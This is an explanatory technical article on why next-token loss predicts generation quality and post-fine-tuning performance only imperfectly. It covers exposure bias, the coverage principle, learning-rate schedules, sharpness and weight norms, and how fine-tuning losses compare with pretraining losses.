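Developers always give the model the real preceding tokens when they compute the loss, and they do the same in training, a practice called teacher forcing. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) explains that this follows from the chain rule of probability, by which the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the actual tokens before it. A user, however, sees text that the model has continued from its own earlier words.

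Generation and scoring differ in what happens after a bad prediction. Suppose a base model continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" The text now looks like a quiz, so a third question becomes even more likely. During scoring, the model may also give "What" a high probability as the next word, but the software then supplies the real next word, "The", and the model predicts the rest of the answer from there. The mistake raises the loss only at that one token, because the later predictions are based on the real text.

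A model's responses can get much worse while its loss barely changes. Suppose a good model is altered so that, at each step, it has a 1% chance of picking a completely random token. Its probability for any real token falls by at most 1%, so its loss rises by at most about 0.01 nats per token. But 87% of its 200-token responses will contain at least one random pick, and the average response will contain two. Later tokens that depend on a random pick may also be wrong.

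*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes a more extreme case, an image model that uses an excellent generator 1% of the time and produces noise the other 99%. This mixture gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent generator would, so its loss per image is higher by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. That difference is tiny for an image with thousands of pixel values, where good models can differ by thousands of nats.

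The same mixture does well if it is given part of a real image and asked to fill in the rest. The real part is far more probable under the good generator than under the noise, so the mixture then relies almost entirely on the good generator. Next-token scoring helps a language model in the same way, because every prediction comes after real text. A user's prompt is also real text, so it would steer such a mixture toward its good component. But one can build the same kind of mixture for responses alone. If a model responds as a good model would 1% of the time and badly the other 99%, its loss on a good 200-token response is at most 0.023 nats per token higher than the good model's.

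Theis and colleagues also give the reverse example, a model that reproduces stored training images with noise too slight to see. Its pictures are convincing but its loss on new images is very poor, so image quality and loss have to be measured separately.

These are constructed cases, and researchers have long disagreed about how much the problem affects real language models. They usually call it exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own output. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) reports that some studies find a harmful effect and others question it. It treats text generation as a kind of imitation learning and finds that errors do accumulate in models trained on given text. *Generalization in Generation* argues instead that the term describes a failure to generalize by some measure other than likelihood, often one that nobody has specified. The two views are compatible.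 A model with zero divergence from human text would generate text just like it, so the gap comes from the small errors that remain, which affect scoring and generation very differently.

Cao and colleagues measured the gap in base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the first 128 tokens of an article, story or program, along with any accompanying writing prompt or coding problem, and had the model continue for up to 1,024 tokens. They compared the entropy of the model's next-token distributions in its own text with its loss on the human continuation. For a perfect model, the two would match at every position.

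On human text, the loss stayed level or fell slightly as the passage went on. In text the models generated, entropy kept rising, meaning the models grew less certain of what should come next. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) had found the same drift in GPT-2, and earlier work linked it to more errors in the text. This drift is consistent with theory, because if a model has a divergence of ε, its entropy at step t can differ from its loss by as much as ε + √(εt), which grows with length. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) derives a related bound and likewise concludes that, in the worst case, a small error in the loss may provide little control over long generations.

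Making the models larger, which reliably lowers their loss, did little to close the gap in prose. Cao and colleagues' fitted trend implies that making a model ten times larger shrinks the gap by only about 11% for prose, but by roughly half for code. They suggest that rare words and ideas explain the difference. In their simplified theory, a model goes off track when it generates something it saw only once in training. Prose has so many rare items that more data keeps adding new ones, whereas code has fewer. The theory's predictions roughly matched the measured trends, but three datasets provide only weak confirmation.

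Chat models nevertheless produce long, coherent responses, partly because developers sample from them in ways that suppress improbable tokens. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning has a similar effect. It lowered the entropy of the models' own text, excessively so in the largest models, and raised their loss on human text. Tuning thus makes long generations more stable but makes models worse at predicting human writing. The lower entropy is also consistent with the loss of variety in tuned models' responses.

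### The coverage principle

A base model that rarely gives a good response on the first try may still give one once in ten or a hundred tries, and later training can then make such responses common. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies when pretraining produces such a model and how much the loss reveals about it. The paper mainly considers best-of-N sampling, in which the model generates N responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks the best.

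Their central quantity, the coverage profile, compares the probability that the training data gives to a whole response y, after a prompt x, with the probability that the model gives it:

Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N, for prompts and responses drawn from the data

Suppose a certain sentence makes up 20% of the responses to a prompt in the data, and the model produces it 1% of the time. The ratio of the two frequencies is 20, so the sentence counts as missed at N = 10 but not at N = 50. Cov_N is the share of responses that the model misses, so a higher value means worse coverage.

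Chen and colleagues prove that this quantity largely determines whether best-of-N sampling can succeed. They measure coverage relative to a reference source of responses for the task. If Cov_M is at most one half, drawing at least 2M ln(1/ε) responses brings the average score to within Cov_M + ε of the reference source's. For example, if a model misses 5% of the reference responses at M = 10, 93 tries are enough to come within 6 percentage points of the reference success rate. They also prove that for any model and any N, there is a task on which best-of-N falls short of the reference by at least half of Cov_2N.

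A model with good coverage can still give a poor first response. A base model that answers well 5% of the time has a 95% chance of producing at least one good answer in 60 tries, but a user who asks once will usually get a poor answer.

Coverage is related to the loss because the KL divergence, measured over whole responses, is the average of ln(p/q), while Cov_N is the share of responses for which ln(p/q) is at least ln N. A low average limits how many responses can have very high values:

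Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e)

The proof uses the ratio r = q/p. The quantity r − 1 − ln r is never negative, and its average over the data is at most the KL divergence. For every missed response, r is at most 1/N, so the quantity is at least ln N − 1, which equals ln(N/e). The share of missed responses times ln(N/e) is therefore at most the KL divergence.

The bound weakens as responses get longer, because the divergence adds up over their tokens. A gap of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound is then 10 / (ln N − 1), which stays at or above 1 until N passes about 60,000. Since Cov_N is a probability, a bound of 1 or more gives no information. To guarantee that the model misses no more than 10% of responses, N would have to be about 7 × 10⁴³. For 100-token responses with the same gap per token, an N of about 60,000 would be enough. Chen and colleagues show that no formula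 based on the divergence alone can do much better, because the bound is nearly exact for some pairs of distributions.

### When a lower loss means worse coverage

Chen and colleagues also trained a small transformer on a task in which the divergence and coverage moved in opposite directions. Each prompt described a network of points arranged in layers, and the model had to write out a path from the start to the target. Two layers had two points that led onward and the rest had one, so there were four valid paths. The training data showed only one of the four for each network, chosen by a rule about odd and even numbers in 90% of the networks and by the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to work out which rule applied, but doing so was too hard for the model.

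The researchers first trained the model on an even mix of networks with the first rule, the second rule and randomly chosen paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mix. The divergence fell throughout fine-tuning, but coverage improved at first and then got worse during the second half, as the model concentrated on the more common rule. With many tries per prompt, coverage predicted success better than the divergence did.

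A simplified version of the task shows how this can happen. Suppose that the model cannot tell which rule applies and divides its probability between the two corresponding paths:

| Measure | Even split | 90/10 split |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL divergence, in nats | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Responses missed at N = 5 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with one try | 50% | 82% |
| Success with the best of five tries | 96.9% | 94.1% |

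The 90/10 split has the lower divergence and is better for a user who gets one response. But it gives the correct path for the rarer networks a probability of only 10%, so it does worse when the user gets several. Whether the fall in loss is an improvement therefore depends on how people will use the model.

Chen and colleagues propose a tournament for choosing among checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training). For each checkpoint in a pair, it counts the held-out examples to which the other checkpoint gives at least N times as much probability. A checkpoint's score is its highest count across all its pairings, and the lowest score wins. In the path-finding task, this picked a better model for repeated sampling than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest divergence did.

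### Why next-token training often gives good coverage anyway

The same theory also supports next-token training. A few responses missing from the training data can make the divergence very large. If one response in 1,000 is of a rare kind, a training set of 500 examples has a 61% chance of containing none of that kind. A model that copies the observed frequencies would then give the rare kind zero probability, which makes the divergence infinite. Yet the model misses only 0.1% of responses, however large N is.

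Chen and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If training finds the model with the highest likelihood on n examples, then with high probability, and up to constant factors:

Cov_N ≤ C₁ / ln N + C₂

C₁ and C₂ depend on how rich the set of candidate models is, and both shrink as n grows. The formula has no term for the length of the response, unlike comparable guarantees for the divergence. The main idea is that each training response a model misses lowers its log-likelihood by at least ln N relative to the true distribution. The true distribution is assumed to be one of the candidates, so the candidate with the highest likelihood must fit the training data at least as well as the true distribution does. That candidate can make up for only a limited number of misses by doing better on other examples, so it cannot have missed many.

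A second path-finding experiment supported this. The researchers trained models on networks with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate layers, a small share of which were too hard to learn. The final divergence grew in proportion to path length, while coverage stayed about the same.

The proof relies on several assumptions that real training does not fully meet:

- One of the candidate models must match the data's distribution exactly. Without this, the highest-likelihood model can have worse coverage than another candidate. The first path-finding model, which could not learn to tell the two kinds of network apart, was in a similar position.
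- Training must find the model with the highest likelihood. For a simplified class of models, Chen and colleagues show that basic stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each example, can bring back the dependence on length. Rescaling the adjustments removes it again.
- The examples must consist of prompts and responses, with the same mix of prompts in pretraining and in later use. This is closer to SFT than to pretraining on web pages.
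- The data must already contain good responses with reasonable frequency.

The scarcity of answers on the web matters again for the last assumption. Suppose a model misses 1% of the responses in its data. If 10% of the responses are good, the misses could all fall among them, and the model would miss 10% of the good ones. If only 1% are good, it could miss every one, and the theorem would guarantee nothing. Web text therefore doesn't have to answer most requests for a base model to be worth tuning, but it has to answer them often enough.

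## Pretrained models compared by loss and by quality after tuning

The coverage principle shows that two base models with the same loss can differ in which good responses they are likely to produce, so they may also respond differently to SFT. Researchers have tested this by fine-tuning several base models in the same way and comparing the results. When models differ greatly in scale, the one with the lower loss is usually better after tuning. Among models of the same size, loss predicts quality after tuning much less reliably, and some changes to pretraining lower the loss but make the tuned model slightly worse.

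### Pretraining without learning-rate decay

The learning rate sets how much each training step changes a model's weights. With a high rate, training progresses quickly but keeps overshooting, so developers usually lower the rate later in pretraining, to a tenth of its peak or to zero. This learning-rate decay reduces the loss. Some schedules lower the rate gradually throughout the run, along a straight line or a cosine curve. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only near the end.

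In *Pre-training LLM Without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do better after SFT if the learning rate does not decay during pretraining. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens and 8-billion-parameter models on 500 billion. At each size, one model kept a constant learning rate after a brief warmup. Six others used linear, cosine or WSD schedules, ending at either zero or 10% of the peak rate. They then fine-tuned all the models on a Tulu 3 SFT dataset and tested them on AlpacaEval, MMLU and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead a model to repeat common misconceptions.

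The best learning rate for fine-tuning can differ from one base model to another. The team therefore fine-tuned each base model at a range of rates, from 0.0000005 to 0.001, and kept the version of each with the highest AlpacaEval score. Comparing base models at a single rate may show only which of them suits that rate.

| Size and pretraining schedule | Pretraining loss | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average after SFT |
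| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B, constant rate | 2.431 | 84.0 | 43.4 | 35.9 | 54.4 |
| 1B, WSD to 10% (best average with decay) | 2.364 | 83.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 | 54.1 |
| 1B, WSD to zero (lowest loss) | 2.360 | 82.3 | 40.2 | 36.7 | 53.1 |
| 8B, constant rate | 2.119 | 79.7 | 42.5 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
| 8B, linear to zero (lowest loss and best average with decay) | 1.992 | 78.4 | 40.6 | 42.8 | 53.9 |

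The models trained with a constant learning rate had higher pretraining losses than the best models with decay, by 0.071 nats per token at 1B and 0.127 at 8B. After SFT, their average scores were higher than those of any model with decay, by 0.3 points at 1B and 1.1 at 8B.

These gains are small. AlpacaEval is the only one of the three tests that measures how well a response does what the prompt asks. The constant-rate 1B model led on it by 0.1 points, and its advantage in the average came from TruthfulQA. At 8B, the constant-rate model led the next-best schedule on AlpacaEval by 1.1 points. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the choice of prompts alone. Yano and colleagues also report only one model per schedule and no error bars, so random variation between pretraining runs could explain a difference of this size.

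The constant rate also gave the best tuned average when the team added a mid-training stage (by 0.8 points at 1B and 1.1 at 8B), when they pretrained a 1B model on 2 trillion tokens (0.7), and when they combined the two (1.4). These results are more convincing together than individually, because the constant rate is unlikely to have come out ahead in all six comparisons by chance. The effect is probably real but modest, and the more important result may be that a loss 0.127 nats higher did no visible harm.

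Among the models with decay, loss was still informative. In the mid-training experiments, seven combinations of schedules at each size included decay at some stage. For these, the rank correlation between lower loss and a higher average score after SFT was 0.96 at 1B and 0.71 at 8B, where 1 means the two orderings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The main exception was the model that never went through decay, which had a relatively high loss and the best score.

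One possible reason is that fine-tuning provides the learning-rate decay that pretraining lacked. The 1B constant-rate model finished pretraining at a learning rate of 0.0003, which was also the peak rate selected for SFT in the sweep. The SFT schedule then lowered the rate to zero. If much of the benefit of decay comes from letting the weights settle, a model can get that benefit during SFT instead. The loss at the end of pretraining would then make the constant-rate model look worse than it is.

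### Flat and sharp minima

Yano and colleagues explain their result by the shape of the loss around the pretrained weights. In a sharp minimum, a small change to the weights raises the loss a lot. In a flat one, the weights can move further before the model loses much of what it learned. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a short derivation. If pretraining ends at weights θ and fine-tuning changes them by Δ, the new pretraining loss is approximately:

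L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the slope of the loss and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes the loss's curvature in every direction. After long pretraining the slope is close to zero, so only the last term remains. The rise in pretraining loss is then half the squared distance the weights moved, times the curvature in that direction. If fine-tuning raises the pretraining loss of a flat model by 0.05 nats, the same movement raises it by 0.15 nats in a model with three times the curvature.

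Learning rate decay seems to make minima sharper. In Yano and colleagues' 1B models, the sum of the curvatures over all weights was two to three times as high with decay as without it. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) studied larger models and also found that sharpness rises when the learning rate falls. The link between sharpness and quality after tuning is less certain. Yano and colleagues report a correlation of −0.71 between the two, but with only seven models, chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about 7% of the time.

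Watts and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by changing the sharpness. They used sharpness-aware minimization, which at each step finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, then trains the model to do well despite that change. They pretrained a 60-million-parameter model this way on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on computer code. Its loss on pretraining text rose by 0.1 nats, compared with 0.5 for an ordinarily pretrained model fine-tuned to the same loss on code. The flatter models also forgot less than ordinary models that had the same pretraining loss before fine-tuning, so the advantage did not come from having trained less.

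These experiments measured forgetting, not how well the models followed instructions. The benefit was smallest for Tulu 3, the only one of the five fine-tuning datasets made up of general instructions, possibly because it most resembled the pretraining text. Flatness after tuning may matter even less. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, among models with the same fine-tuning loss, flatness did not reliably predict which ones a judge would prefer.

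### Marin's opposite result

Marin, a project that develops language models in the open, found that a schedule with less decay made a model worse after SFT. In Marin's *Experiment 950*, the team pretrained three models with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used a WSD schedule (which the write-up also calls linear) with a peak rate of 0.001. The others used cosine schedules with peaks of 0.001 and 0.0003. All three ended with very similar losses. The team then fine-tuned each model four times with the same recipe:

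| Pretraining schedule | Average AlpacaEval score | Range over four runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WSD, high rate | 0.57 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Cosine, high rate | 0.88 | 0.61–1.21 |
| Cosine, low rate | 1.10 | 0.83–1.28 |

The WSD model's average is clearly below the low-rate cosine model's, by about 3.6 standard errors. Its gap from the high-rate cosine model is less than two standard errors and could be chance. All the scores are very low. If they are percentages, as AlpacaEval scores usually are, the models won only about five to nine of 805 comparisons, so the test was too hard to show much about their ability. The team pretrained only one model per schedule, so repeating the SFT does not show how much the result depends on the pretraining run.

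The Marin team attributes the result to weight norms, which measure the overall size of a model's weights. Language models rescale the output of many layers to a standard size, so doubling the weights in those layers leaves the predictions unchanged. But the usual optimizers take steps of roughly the same size however large the weights are. If the weights are twice as large, each step changes the model's behavior about half as much. *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches* (2026) describes this as a fall in the effective learning rate.

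Spending longer at a high learning rate makes the weights grow, and the WSD model had the largest weights. This growth barely affected the pretraining loss, but it meant that a standard SFT recipe changed the model too little. The WSD model's slightly higher loss during SFT fits this explanation. The team's earlier experience with an 8-billion-parameter model fits it too. That model followed instructions very badly after an SFT recipe that had worked for OLMo and Llama 3. Raising the fine-tuning learning rate solved much of the problem, although the team also fixed some chat-template bugs.

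Marin's result may therefore differ from that of Yano and colleagues because Marin did not sweep the fine-tuning learning rate. In Yano and colleagues' sweep, the best rate was 0.0003 for the constant-rate 1B model and 0.0001 for all six 1B models with decay. If they had used 0.0001 throughout, the constant-rate model would have been tuned at a third of its best rate and might well have done worse than the models with decay. In a workshop version of their paper, Watts and colleagues also compared WSD with cosine schedules, sweeping the fine-tuning rate for each model. They found that WSD gave the better trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting the old one. Sweeping the rate on Marin's three models would test the explanation directly.

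Weight norms also complicate the flat-minimum explanation. In a layer whose output is normalized, doubling the weights divides the curvature by four, so a two- to threefold difference in sharpness could come from weights that are 1.4 to 1.7 times as large. To some extent, "flat" models may just have larger weights, which makes them forget less at a given fine-tuning learning rate because each step changes the weights proportionally less.

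Models with smaller weights can also perform well after tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and is separate from learning-rate decay. They pretrained five groups of models with up to 4 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In four groups, the best results after tuning came from a higher weight decay than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss. In the fifth, the same weight decay was best for both. For example, a 1B model trained on 140 tokens per parameter had the lowest pretraining loss at the usual setting of 0.1 but performed best after tuning at 0.3.

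### How often perplexity picks the better model

In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) studied the problem developers face when they have several base models of the same size but lack the resources to fine-tune them all. They pretrained 50 versions of a 1B-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the training objective, the mix of text and the learning rate. They then fine-tuned every version on three kinds of task and compared all 1,225 pairs to see whether the model with the lower perplexity was better after tuning.

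| Task after fine-tuning | Lower perplexity picks the better model | Best example-based test picks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commonsense questions | 33% | 70% |
| Questions with a retrieved document | 38% | 77% |
| Questions answered from memory | 35% | 70% |

Predictions based on perplexity were right far less than half the time, which is what a coin toss would achieve. A result this far below chance suggests that something in the experiment both raised perplexity and improved the tuned models.

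The training objectives are the likely cause. Half of the 50 versions were trained at least partly on span corruption, in which the model fills in missing pieces of a text. This trains next-token prediction less directly, but it seems to have helped the models on these tasks. One version trained only on span corruption had a perplexity of 3.3 and scored 75.3 on commonsense questions after tuning. A version trained on ordinary next-token prediction at the same learning rate had a perplexity of 2.6 and scored 70.9. Perplexity measured on filled-in gaps predicted quality after tuning much better, and choosing by it gave the right model 61% to 70% of the time.

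The 33% to 38% figures therefore apply to this mixture of objectives, and they are not a reason to prefer the model with the higher loss when comparing ordinary next-token models. Zeng and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on a particular task rather than on general conversations, so the figures are weak evidence about chat assistants.

The best single alternative was to give each base model several worked examples, with retrieved documents, and score its answers. A classifier that combined this test with four other measures, including both kinds of perplexity, did better on two of the three tasks. On models held out of its training, it picked the better of two models about 75% of the time for both commonsense questions and questions answered from memory, compared with 69% and 68% for the single test. Unlike the single test, though, the classifier has to learn from models that have already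 been fine-tuned. Both methods were close to chance for pairs that were nearly equal after tuning, and about 90% accurate for the pairs that differed most. Perplexity picked the better model less often as the difference grew.

### When longer pretraining makes tuning worse

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports cases in which pretraining a model on more text made it worse after tuning, even though more text nearly always lowers the loss. The researchers took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each one on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Before tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval and about 2% lower on ARC, a school science test. The researchers call this catastrophic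 overtraining. They did not find it in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues point out that later checkpoints from a single run have trained on more text but also at a lower learning rate. To separate the two effects, they pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. When they added random noise to the weights, the same amount of noise did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Past a certain point, this extra damage outweighed the benefit of further training. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect.

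The researchers also analyzed a simplified linear network, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the network's error by σ². But if random noise with variance γ² is then added to the weights, the learned pattern also adds at least 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the width of the network. A pattern weaker than 2dγ² therefore adds more error than it removes. Because the network learns the weakest patterns last, extra training eventually increases the error measured after the noise is added, even though it keeps reducing the error measured before.

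In practice, developers choose a learning rate for fine-tuning that suits each model. Springer and colleagues did this with small models in "Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune". Longer pretraining eventually made the models forget more of what they had learned in pretraining on four of six fine-tuning tasks. Despite the paper's title, it worsened performance on the fine-tuning task itself for only two of the six, both of them classification tasks.

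Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that learning-rate decay is a more important cause of forgetting during fine-tuning than the number of tokens. In SmolLM3, the learning rate stayed constant until the final part of pretraining. Sharpness was level until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply, and checkpoints from that final part forgot much more during fine-tuning. Sharpness jumped in the same way in Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They also measured forgetting on general tests, not the quality of responses to instructions.

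Learning rate decay may not be the whole explanation, because Springer and colleagues saw the effect in small models that had all finished with a learning rate of zero. But a longer run with decay also spends more steps at low learning rates, so this comparison does not fully separate decay from longer training as causes.

Both groups found that the damage depends heavily on the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four 1B models at several rates and found that, at equal training loss, those tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities. This might help explain an earlier, more favorable result from Sun and Dredze (2024). In *Amuro & Char*, they also fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B, using a learning rate of only 0.000002 for general instructions. They found that further pretraining brought gains that appeared only after fine-tuning, on tasks where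 the base model had shown no progress.

### Thirteen small models

*Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32l*, published by the developer Giles Thomas in April 2026, shows how much quality after tuning can vary between similar models. Thomas compared 11 models he had trained, each about the size of GPT-2 small, with OpenAI's GPT-2 small and medium. He fine-tuned each one on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, until its loss on held-out examples began to rise. GPT-5.4 then scored the models' responses to new instructions. Thomas gave it all the models' responses together so that it would score them by the same standard, and repeated the scoring three times.

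| Model | Pretraining loss | Average score | Rank by score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.231 | 42.19 | 1 |
| GPT-2 small | 3.500 | 19.00 | 2 |
| Improved recipe, one GPU | 3.538 | 18.65 | 3 |
| Improved recipe, eight GPUs | 3.578 | 11.91 | 13 |
| Cloud run, A100 40 GB | 3.674 | 18.16 | 4 |
| Baseline, one GPU | 3.684 | 13.36 | 10 |
| Baseline, eight GPUs | 3.692 | 17.10 | 6 |
| Cloud run, H100 | 3.725 | 14.53 | 8 |
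| Cloud run, A100 80 GB | 3.730 | 12.85 | 11 |
| Cloud run, B200 | 3.771 | 13.99 | 9 |
| First local run | 3.944 | 12.46 | 12 |
| Educational text, longer run | 4.135 | 16.95 | 7 |
| Educational text | 4.167 | 17.97 | 5 |

The rank correlation between low loss and high score is 0.47 across all 13 models, but only 0.12 among Thomas's own 11 models. The overall figure is higher because the two OpenAI models have both the lowest losses and the highest scores.

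Two of Thomas's models were trained on educational text, while the other nine were trained on a broader sample of the web. Like Wettig and colleagues' filtered models, those two may predict general web text worse but answer questions better. Leaving them out raises the correlation to 0.40, which is still too weak to rule out chance with only nine models.

The two models trained with the improved recipe differed in loss by only 0.04 nats, but they scored 18.65 and 11.91 after fine-tuning. They started from identical weights and used the same data and settings. One trained on a single GPU (the type of chip used for training) and the other on eight, which changed how the software divided up the calculations. Judge noise probably doesn't explain the gap, since the three scores for either model differed by less than 1.5 points. When Thomas repeated the fine-tuning, the gap was still 6.6 points.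 It was 4.4 points when he gave every model exactly four passes through the data, and 6.3 with seven.

The baseline models were another such pair, and their gap was less stable. The eight-GPU version led by 3.7 points at first, but the two were level when Thomas repeated the fine-tuning. Repeating SFT can therefore change a score by several points, enough to reorder most of the table. Thomas suggests that some pretrained models end up with weights from which fine-tuning can't easily reach a good solution. He calls this a hand-wavy working model and found no consistent type of error that would explain the low scores.

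These results come from very small models that answer most instructions badly, so they may not apply to the models people use. But they show that even repeating a pretraining run can produce a model that responds quite differently to SFT.

### Where loss does predict

Loss predicts quality after tuning much more reliably when models differ a lot in scale. Yano and colleagues' 8B models all had lower losses than their 1B models. After tuning, the 8B models scored 41 to 44 on MMLU and the 1B models scored 36 to 37, but the 8B models did no better on TruthfulQA. The AlpacaEval scores can't be compared across sizes because the team compared each model's responses with those of a reference model of the same size. InstructGPT beat a far larger GPT-3, but this does not contradict the pattern because only InstructGPT had been tuned.

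Studies that cover a range of scales find regular relationships between pretraining loss and performance after tuning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses pretraining loss, model size and the number of training tokens to predict how well a model does in later reinforcement learning, with a formula fitted to 36 runs. The paper tests the formula by predicting each run's results from the other 35. Errors in estimating the pretraining loss accounted for a significant part of the formula's error, which is further evidence that the loss helps predict later performance.

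*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared models of several sizes, trained with different methods for making better use of limited data. When benchmark results were plotted against validation loss, all the models fell on a single curve. However, these were base models, and some of the benchmarks measured only the probability a model gave to the correct answer. A curve like this can also fit well over a wide range and still put two models with similar losses in the wrong order.

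The size of a difference in loss does not by itself show whether it will carry over to the tuned model:

| What differed between the two base models | Difference in loss (nats per token) | Better after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of GPUs (Thomas) | 0.04 | Lower loss, by 6.7 points |
| Learning-rate decay, 1B (Yano and colleagues) | 0.07 | Higher loss, by 0.3 points |
| Learning-rate decay, 8B (Yano and colleagues) | 0.13 | Higher loss, by 1.1 points |
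| Training objective, 1B (Zeng and colleagues) | 0.24 | Higher loss, by 4.4 points |
| GPT-2 small or medium (Thomas) | 0.27 | Lower loss, by 23.2 points |
| 1B or 8B, constant rate (Yano and colleagues) | 0.31 | Lower loss, by 6.8 points on MMLU |

The losses come from different test texts and the scores from different tests, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But the cause of a difference in loss appears to matter more than its size. The model with lower loss scored worse after tuning when a change of objective produced a gap of 0.24 nats, but better when a larger model produced a gap of 0.27 nats. Developers can therefore rely on loss more when choosing a model's size. They need to fine-tune and test the candidates, with a sweep of learning rates for each, when choosing between schedules, objectives or kinds of text at a fixed size.

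## What the low losses reported for fine-tuning measure

During SFT, developers track the fine-tuning loss, which is often much lower than the pretraining loss. The 8-billion-parameter models that Yano and colleagues pretrained finished with a loss of about 2 nats per token, while fine-tuning losses for models of that size are often between 0.2 and 0.8. In perplexity, that is a drop from about 7 to between 1.2 and 2.2. Most of this drop occurs because the two losses are averaged over different text, and the fine-tuning loss usually leaves out the prompts, rather than because the model has improved.

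### Why subtracting one loss from the other is meaningless

Any next-token loss is the entropy of the text plus the divergence from the text to the model, so:

pretraining loss − fine-tuning loss = (entropy of web text − entropy of responses) + (base model's divergence on web text − tuned model's divergence on responses)

Training can't change the first bracket. The second bracket compares two different models on two different kinds of text, so it doesn't measure progress either.

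A full comparison needs four numbers, and developers usually publish two. Here is an invented example, in nats per token:

| Model | Loss on web text | Loss on responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Tuned | 2.1 | 0.6 |

SFT lowered the model's loss on responses by 0.3 nats, from 0.9 to 0.6. Comparing the base model's loss on web text, 2.0, with the tuned model's loss on responses gives a larger difference of 1.4 nats. The other 1.1 nats are there because the responses were much easier to predict than web text even before SFT. SFT also made the model slightly worse at predicting web text, as Cao and colleagues found with real tuned models.

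### Losses of small open models

Users of nanochat, the training code behind Minder's models, often publish their full logs. In October 2025 a user named richardprobe posted one for a 561-million-parameter model, *Full Training detail on 8 A100s (exclude the optional RL)*. Minder has published fine-tuning losses for smaller models in *Scaling Ladder*, and a pretraining loss for the 973-million-parameter model in *nanochat-d26 ClimbMix base model (973M)*. These are the figures in bits per byte:

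| Model and stage | Text scored | Bits per byte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 561M, after pretraining (richardprobe) | Held-out web text | 0.814 |
| 561M, after mid-training (richardprobe) | Held-out mid-training data | 0.396 |
| 973M, after pretraining (Minder) | Held-out web text | 0.723 |
| 135M, after SFT (Minder) | Held-out part of the SFT mixture | 0.367 |
| 268M, after SFT (Minder) | Held-out part of the SFT mixture | 0.325 |

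In richardprobe's run, pretraining took 21,400 steps. Mid-training, which in nanochat uses mostly conversations, took another 765, and the reported loss halved. The loss fell this much because the validation text changed, not because the model became twice as good at predicting text in 4% more steps. When richardprobe tested the model in chat format after mid-training, it got 31% of the ARC-Easy science questions right, compared with 25% for guessing, and 4% of the GSM8K mathematics problems.

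The same log gives the loss after SFT as 1.01 nats per token. Converting this to bits per byte requires the average length of the response tokens, which the log doesn't include. The tokenizer averaged 4.86 bytes per token on a sample of web text, 2.56 on code and 1.90 on mathematics, so the loss would be 0.30 bits per byte if the responses resembled the web text and 0.77 if they resembled the mathematics. The web-text loss of 0.814 bits per byte is about 2.74 nats per token, so the fine-tuning loss is lower in either unit, but by an uncertain amount. *NanoChat SFT* (2025), a model card for another run with the same number of SFT examples and steps, reports a similar loss of 1.07 nats. Nanochat's fine-tuning script, *chat_sft.py*, now computes bits per byte, which makes newer runs easier to compare.

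Minder's figure of 0.367 for the 135M model, listed under "SFT val bpb", is the loss on a held-out part of the fine-tuning mixture. It is easy to mistake for a very low pretraining loss, which would be measured on web pages. Minder plots the small base models' losses on web text in charts, so the closest printed figure is 0.723, for the 973M model. The much smaller 135M model probably predicts web text somewhat worse than that, so its fine-tuning loss is about half its pretraining loss, or a little less.

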